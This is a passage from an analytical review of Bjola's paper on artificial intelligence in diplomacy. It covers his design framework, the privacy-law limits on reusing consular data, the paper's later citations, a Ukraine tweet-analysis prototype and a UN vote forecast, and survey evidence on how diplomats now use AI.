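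For the *task*, the ministry decides whether AI should augment people or replace them, and whether to take a *data-informed* approach, in which a human controls how data leads to action, or a *data-driven* one, in which the AI largely shapes and carries out the action. A consular chatbot is data-driven and replaces people, while an assistant that gives information to a negotiator augments the negotiator. Bjola also allows for intermediate cases, such as a network of AI assistants that runs an online campaign under human supervision.

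*Innovation* is mostly about framing the problem, and this is the best part of the framework. If an embassy that wants help with crises defines the problem as a lack of reliable information for its staff, it needs a tool that collects and interprets data quickly. It needs a communication tool instead if the problem is reaching citizens in danger. The ministry also has to choose the kind of analytics and look for blind spots. For example, a tool that contacts citizens after a terrorist attack may be useless after an earthquake if the phone network is down.

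*Integration* means that the ministry turns events into digital records, algorithms look for patterns in those records, and somebody acts on the results. Bjola's example is an assistant for fighting disinformation, which is useful only if it can gather data from many sources, identify the main sources and patterns of disinformation, and produce strategies for countering them.

In *deployment*, the ministry asks whether it has the money, expertise and training to run the tool, and at what scale. Bjola also recommends considering related technologies, such as 3D printing for development projects or virtual reality for managing embassy logistics. This fits badly with his advice to start from the service, since an embassy with a logistics problem may only need a better spreadsheet. Leaving the question of resources until deployment is also unhelpful for the small foreign services he worries about,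 which would design the whole tool before asking whether they could afford it.

### The diaspora example

Bjola applies the framework to an imaginary ministry that wants closer ties with its diaspora. He rules out full automation, at least at first, because the work depends on relationships and on balancing both sides' interests. AI would instead help diplomats understand who belongs to the diaspora and what they want. This approach is data-informed, though it could become data-driven if there is eventually too much data for a diplomat to handle.

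The ministry could frame its aim as political mobilisation before an election at home, economic partnership, cultural relations, or lobbying of the host government. Bjola assumes that it prefers cultural relations, which he scores +1 on a scale from -1 to +1. He then uses the scale to compare kinds of analytics:

- Descriptive analytics gets +1, because it can show where people live, what they talk about and how influential they are. Its blind spot is that they may not want to work with the ministry.
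- Diagnostic analytics could explain why people take part in cultural activities, but he expects it to add little because their motives change too easily.
- Predictive analytics could estimate the conditions for online engagement and its likely impact, as long as the ministry remembers that predictions only hold for a limited time.

Bjola chooses description and prediction. But if people's motives are too changeable to diagnose, their behaviour should also be hard to predict. The scores don't help, because he gives no method for arriving at them, so they only record a judgement the ministry has already made.

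Next the ministry gathers its data. Electoral registration lists and consular records give a profile of the community, but they change only with an election or a passport renewal. Local news and social media data from the embassy's and ministry's accounts are more up to date, so Bjola suggests weighting the two sets differently. The AI looks for cultural themes, maps influential people online and offline, and uses regression (a way of estimating how one thing varies with others) to find good ways of engaging people. One weakness is that people who interact with an embassy's accounts are already in touch with it, so the ministry may learn very little about those it has never reached.

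To build the model, the ministry combines the data and splits them, usually 70% for training and 30% for testing. With 10,000 social media posts, it would train the model on 7,000 and test it on the other 3,000, to check that the model had found general patterns and not just memorised the posts. The ministry tunes competing models of text, social networks and engagement, and picks the "optimal" one. That model should indicate the themes, influencers and format for joint cultural campaigns, perhaps with some virtual reality. Bjola expects embassies to need the ministry's help, since they would probably lack the resources to do this alone, and other embassies could learn from the results.

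Bjola doesn't say what the model should be optimal at. It might be very good at predicting which posts get likes, but that would be little help in judging whether a festival would bring people closer to their home country. If the ministry also uses the same 3,000 posts to choose between many models, the winner will probably look better than it is, because some of its success will be luck. A more useful test would be to have staff plan the campaign alone in one city and with the AI system's help in another, then compare attendance, cost and how many people come back.

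The framework does not include such a test. It sets out what a ministry should decide, but Bjola gives no costs, measures of success or rule for when to stop. The framework also omits his discussion of exit points. He could have added a fifth step in which the ministry sets a target before the campaign, checks the result afterwards, and drops the tool if it falls short.

### Electoral and consular records

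Bjola adds that the ministry must strictly follow local privacy regulations. This condition could rule out much of the example. The *purpose limitation* rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

Consular records often have a narrow purpose. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *ELEFAND crisis prevention list*, Germans abroad can register so that the ministry can reach them in a crisis. Someone who registered in case of an earthquake would probably not expect the embassy to use their details for an unrelated purpose, such as planning a film festival.

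The rule has exceptions. The Data Protection Hub, a data protection lawyer's website, lists consent, authorisation by statute, and archiving, research or statistics. A Swiss law on LexFind shows what such a statute might look like, though Switzerland is outside the EU. It lets the foreign ministry process data on citizens abroad when it needs the data for its tasks under a 2014 act. A ministry with a similar law would still have to check that cultural campaigns were among its tasks. Without one, it could perhaps count its citizens by city and age under the statistics exception, but it would have a much weaker case for using the records to identify and approach influential individuals. The simplest solution, which Bjola doesn't mention, would be to ask people whether they want to take part.

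An embassy may have to consider the rules at home as well as the "local" regulations of its host country. According to Mondaq's *EDPB issues much awaited guidance on GDPR's territorial scope*, the GDPR may apply to an EU country's embassies and consulates outside the EU.

A later case in Greece shows the risk of reusing voters' data. In June 2023 the interior ministry made a file for internal use with the email addresses and phone numbers of registered voters abroad. Reuters reported that it covered more than 20,000 people. Somebody leaked the file, and it eventually reached Anna-Michelle Asimakopoulou, a member of the European Parliament, who emailed the voters before the 2024 European elections. According to its *Fine and order for compliance to a MEP*, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority fined the ministry €400,000 and Asimakopoulou €40,000, and found that voters could not reasonably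 have expected this use of their data. The fines may not be final, since The Press Project's *Fines for expatriate email data leak by Asimakopoulou to be reviewed* reported that Greece's Council of State would review them.

The Greek case isn't a direct precedent for Bjola's example, because it involved a leak and a politician's message, and the legal grounds given in *Hellenic SA*, the European Data Protection Board's summary, don't include purpose limitation. The case is closer to political mobilisation before an election, which Bjola lists as a possible aim for the ministry without any special warning.

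Privacy law also offers the least protection to citizens of authoritarian states, who may need it most. In Bjola's example, a government records where its citizens abroad live, what they discuss and who influences them. A ministry could use these records to invite a popular novelist to a festival, but they could also help an authoritarian government find the organisers of an exiled opposition, and its own privacy laws would be unlikely to stop it. Bjola warns elsewhere that AI could help such governments monitor their citizens. Yet in his framework he has ministries look for blind spots that might make the tool fail, and never has them consider how it could harm the people in the data.

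## What became of the paper and its judgements, 2020 to 2026

Other researchers seem to have made little use of Bjola's paper. Of five works on AI and diplomacy from 2022 to 2025 that might have discussed it, only one clearly cites it, and only in passing. AI has changed so much since January 2020 that some of his statements about it are now wrong. But the limited evidence on how diplomats use AI fits his expectation that they would use it for routine work first.

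### Who cited it

The only citation is by Sevin and Eken (2024) in *Yet another turn*, a short article on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content. They cite the January paper for the point that existing digital tools give diplomats new ways to communicate, whereas they say generative AI can do tasks that only people could do before. This is an odd use of the paper, since Bjola had already written about consular chatbots that replace staff and imagined a machine that could chair a United Nations committee.

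The argument, first published in the Elcano version in October 2019, did no better. *Diplomacy and AI* (2022), by Volker Stanzel and Daniel Voelsen of the Berlin think tank SWP, has a footnote to a blog post by Bjola, dated 8 November 2019, with the same title as his paper. The post appeared less than four weeks after the Elcano version, so it was probably a reprint or an adaptation. Either way, the footnote is not a citation of the January paper.

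The other three works cite neither version, though all of them cite Bjola. *AI-assisted diplomatic decision-making during crises* (Pokhriyal and Koebe, 2023) cites his work on the pandemic and his 2022 follow-up on crisis management. *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025) cites several of his books and articles. It also sorts uses of AI into operational, tactical and strategic levels, as Bjola had sorted decisions, but these levels are common in management writing and could easily have come from elsewhere.

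The most surprising omission is in *The Role of Generative AI in Global Diplomatic Practices*, a literature review by Bano, Chaudhri and Zowghi (2023). They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for works that combine "diplomacy" with "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "digital", and found 230. Bjola's title contains two of those terms. Their reference list has 13 entries that he wrote or edited, counting one journal article twice, but it includes neither this paper nor the Elcano version. Perhaps the databases cover journals and books better than working papers, in which case the omission is weak evidence about the paper's quality.

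Five works are a small sample, and other authors may have cited the paper. Still, a reader would expect at least one of these five to dispute Bjola's ratings or try out his framework.

### Starting from the tool

Sevin and Eken make an objection relevant to the paper. They argue that if researchers ask how diplomacy can adapt to AI, they will concentrate on the parts of diplomacy that suit computers, such as analysing data, and neglect trust and empathy. They think the field has made this mistake before. After Sweden opened an embassy in the virtual world Second Life, a few other countries followed and scholars discussed how diplomacy should adapt to virtual worlds, but all the embassies had closed by the time Sevin and Eken wrote.

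They illustrate what a computer misses with research on the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. A program in this research treated other players as trustworthy if they had kept their promises so far. They say trust between countries takes much longer to build and depends on culture and history. They point to Jordan and Israel, which trust-building helped move from conflict to cooperation over water in the 1990s.

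The question they criticise, about how diplomacy can adapt to AI, is a quotation from another scholar, Didzis Kļaviņš. Bjola's own rule is to start from the service a ministry wants to improve, which is close to their advice to identify diplomacy's problems and then see whether AI helps. But he states this rule in his chapter on design, by which point the ministry has already chosen a task. In his earlier chapter on where to begin, he looks for tasks that suit AI, and he gives consular services a high rating largely because their decisions are routine. A ministry that followed his ratings would start with passports even if its worst problem was a neighbouring country's distrust. The objection therefore applies to his ratings but not to his design framework.

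The objection isn't decisive even there. Issuing passports faster is worthwhile, and Sevin and Eken accept that automated analysis can free diplomats' time for other work. Whether ministries would use that time to build trust or simply cut staff is an empirical question that neither they nor Bjola answer.

They also raise the problem that governments rely for generative AI on commercial companies whose interests may differ from the state's. Bjola's reasons for giving up AI include hacking, cost and surveillance, but not dependence on a supplier.

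### A prototype for the war in Ukraine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Diplomatic Crisis Management* (July 2022), Bjola tried out part of his own argument by building a prototype to help diplomats follow an international crisis. He used Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the test case. He starts from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between the "fog of war", which is the poor quality of information in wartime, and "friction", which is the effect of chance and surprise. He thinks AI could reduce the fog but do little about friction.

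For a foreign ministry, he argues, the fog consists mainly of unclear signals from other governments. The ministry wants to know where each government stands on sanctions or weapons deliveries, how firmly it holds that position, and what might change it. Some signals are confused because the sender hasn't decided; his example is Germany's conflicting positions on sending weapons. Others are deliberately false, such as Russian officials' prewar denials that they planned to invade.

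His full model has three stages, which describe the crisis, predict what will happen and recommend a response. He built only the descriptive stage, since data on past decisions are easier to get than data on decisions nobody has taken yet. The prototype worked as follows:

- On 14 July 2022 it collected 3,985 tweets from foreign ministries, leaders and international bodies, and kept the 729 that mentioned Ukraine.
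- A topic model grouped words that tend to occur together, and found five themes.
- A technique called multidimensional scaling placed the tweets on a map according to how similar they were.
- A network analysis showed which words the authors linked most often.
- A sentiment analysis labelled the emotions in each tweet.

Bjola analysed the tweets with Orange, a data-mining toolkit from the University of Ljubljana. The main theme was solidarity with Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, wrote 17% of the tweets, and Charles Michel of the European Council and Jens Stoltenberg of NATO wrote about 9% each. The tweets were spread widely over the map, which Bjola took as a sign that the common narrative was fluid and unstable. The word network suggested that international support was still strong after five months of war, but only in general terms. Sadness and anger were the most common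 emotions.

He also looked for words that particular leaders used unusually often. Ursula von der Leyen's included "reconstruct" and "invest", and Stoltenberg's included "defence" and "deter". These results are plausible, but a diplomat who reads the news would already know that the head of NATO talks about defence. The result for the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, is more doubtful. Bjola says that Guterres was drawing attention to the humanitarian costs of the war, but his distinctive words included "fossil", "fuel" and "delusion", which sound more like a message about energy or climate.

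Some of the numbers are inconsistent. Bjola says he took at most 75 tweets from each of 28 accounts, or no more than 2,100 in total. His list has 28 countries and organisations, some with more than one account, so he probably counted those instead. But Kuleba's share alone is about 125 tweets, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 75 per account. Bjola also writes that the link between "food" and "security" appears to be strengthening and that signs of fatigue appear to be increasing, but he reports only one collection of tweets, so he has no good basis for saying that anything was changing.

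The more serious problem is that the prototype measures what governments say, not whether they mean it. If Bjola had run it in January 2022, it would have counted Russia's denials like any other tweets. It might have shown a diplomat which governments were repeating a claim, but it could not detect a lie, which was Bjola's own example of the fog.

Bjola acknowledges that he used a small dataset, a single kind of source and conventional techniques. He also says that somebody should compare the prototype's speed and accuracy with those of human experts doing the same task. That comparison would have tested what AI adds to work that ministries already do, which is what he wanted to know. Without it, the prototype shows that one researcher with free software can summarise a few hundred tweets, but not that the summary would improve a decision.

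### A forecast of votes at the United Nations

SWP had already gone further and tested prediction. Its test case was a Russian-led resolution on cybercrime in the UN General Assembly, which passed in 2018 by 94 votes to 59, with 33 abstentions. The resolution's opponents, including the United States and the EU, knew that Russia would return with a new version in 2019 and needed to decide which countries to lobby.

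Stanzel and Voelsen built a model that learned from past votes and from facts about each country, such as its type of government, its economy and the organisations it belonged to. When they applied it to the 2019 vote after the fact, it listed 37 countries as likely to change their position. Stanzel and Voelsen removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, since anyone who knew the subject could see that these countries wouldn't change sides. Of the remaining 34, 21 changed their position, as did another 19 countries that the model hadn't listed.

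The corrected list was right about 62% of the time. A list drawn at random would have been right about 20% of the time, because only 40 of the 193 member states changed. The corrected list would be useful to an ambassador who has time for 30 phone calls but not 190. However, the model missed almost half of the changes, and its list doesn't show which way a country would move, so a country that had abstained might be about to side with Russia.

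That paper says the forecast would have to be at least as good as one diplomats make by traditional methods, and that it is too early to tell whether it is. Bjola's prototype lacks the same comparison. The three obvious mistakes also support his view that AI should begin in a supporting role, because a person could correct them in a minute.

### Narrow AI, the Turing test and two forecasts

In January 2020 Bjola classed all existing AI as "narrow" and expected narrow applications to dominate for the foreseeable future. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years later. General-purpose models of this kind, now the AI systems that diplomats use most, don't fit well into either of his two classes. He defined narrow AI as a program for a single task, but these models can translate a letter, summarise a treaty, draft a speech and write computer code. They don't clearly count as general AI either,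 because he thought that would need some form of self-awareness. He did say that things might change soon, especially if quantum computing made progress, but the change came from language models running on ordinary chips.

His statement about the Turing test is also out of date. He wrote that no machine had passed the test, which he defined as talking for at least five minutes without the questioner being able to tell the machine from a person, and that some researchers thought this mathematically impossible. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. This refutes the claim of impossibility, at least for a test of this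 length, but a machine that passes may still give a ministry bad advice on a treaty.

Bjola did better where he relied on a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2018), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* He reports its forecasts that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026. The survey's standard for translation was lower than "outperform" suggests, since the machine only had to match a fluent bilingual with no skill as a translator, and only for most kinds of text in the most popular languages. AI had reached that level by 2024. Essays came sooner than the researchers expected, since ChatGPT could write a decent one in late 2022. The survey's other dates, such as 2049 for a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery, are still far off, but where its early forecasts were wrong, the dates were too late.

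General-purpose models also expose a gap in Bjola's method. His four levels of analytics cover ways to analyse information but not writing, which is now one of the most common things diplomats use AI for.

### How diplomats use AI now

Mamakou and colleagues surveyed 39 people who work in or around diplomacy. About 40% used AI tools every day, and another 21% every week. The percentages for particular tools suggest that 38 people answered:

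| Tool | Share who use it in diplomatic work |
|---|---|
| Language processing, such as translation and text analysis | 71% |
| Social media and public engagement | 68% |
| Online meetings and collaboration | 58% |
| Text generation | 55% |
| Chatbots | 18% |
| Predictive analytics for assessing risk | 11% |

The sample is small and includes consultants, trainees and think-tank staff, and some of these tools may not involve AI. Even so, the large gap between language tools and prediction fits Bjola's view that prediction would be harder to adopt. The most common barrier, named by 22 people, was a lack of training or resources. Bjola had expected training to be one of the main costs.

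According to Mamakou and colleagues, US State Department staff have a chatbot called StateChat and a central hub called AI.State, which offers machine translation and summaries of diplomatic cables for people moving between embassies. These tools aren't specific to any one of Bjola's four areas. A consul and a trade negotiator can use the same translator, so a ministry no longer has to choose an area before it buys a tool.

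The best example in their review for **consular services**, which Bjola rated strong, is Canada's use of automation and advanced analytics to process visa applications more efficiently. They give no figures for the time saved, and their source is Canada's immigration department, not its foreign ministry. They also say consular chatbots have begun to appear across Europe and beyond. Only seven people in their survey used chatbots, but perhaps few of the respondents do consular work.

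In **crisis management**, SWP researchers worked with PREVIEW, a German Foreign Office early-warning unit, when they built their voting model. Prediction still seems rare elsewhere, with only four users in the Greek survey. Part of the difficulty, according to Pokhriyal and Koebe, is that information is scarce at the start of a crisis and the data that do exist can be biased. For instance, location data from mobile phones over-represent wealthy subscribers, so basing a map on them could divert aid from the people who need it most. Pokhriyal and Koebe want systems to show how uncertain their results are. They also apply a lesson from disaster management, that people use a system in an emergency only if they already use it regularly. This is a good argument for Bjola's plan to begin with routine work, and a reason to doubt that a ministry could buy a crisis tool and leave it unused until a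 crisis.

The evidence on **international negotiations** is weaker than Bjola's strong rating suggests. Mamakou and colleagues repeat another author's claims that diplomats used AI to detect shifts in positions during trade talks in 2019, and that AI found hidden areas of agreement in recent climate talks. They don't name the talks, the countries or the software, so these claims are hard to check. They also don't mention the Cognitive Trade Advisor, the only real tool behind Bjola's rating. Bano and colleagues warn that AI could compromise the confidentiality of negotiations. General-purpose chatbots make this an everyday risk, since a negotiator could paste a fallback position into a commercial service to improve the wording.

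**Public diplomacy** is the area where AI seems most likely to have exceeded Bjola's medium rating. In March 2025 Israel's foreign ministry opened an AI-driven centre that monitors news and social media worldwide and flags about 4,000 items related to Israel a day. Mamakou and colleagues call its effectiveness "outstanding", but the figure measures only how many items the centre flags, not whether the ministry's responses change minds.

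There is better evidence that AI can do that. In experiments, conversations with chatbots have shifted people's political opinions. An embassy would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, and they might discount what it said once they knew which government was behind it.

Bjola gave the medium rating mainly because he thought AI would compete with digital diplomats for their work. Respondents to the Greek survey didn't seem very worried about this. About 58% expected AI to make their work easier and 21% expected it to empower them significantly, while only three people (8%) thought it would diminish their role.
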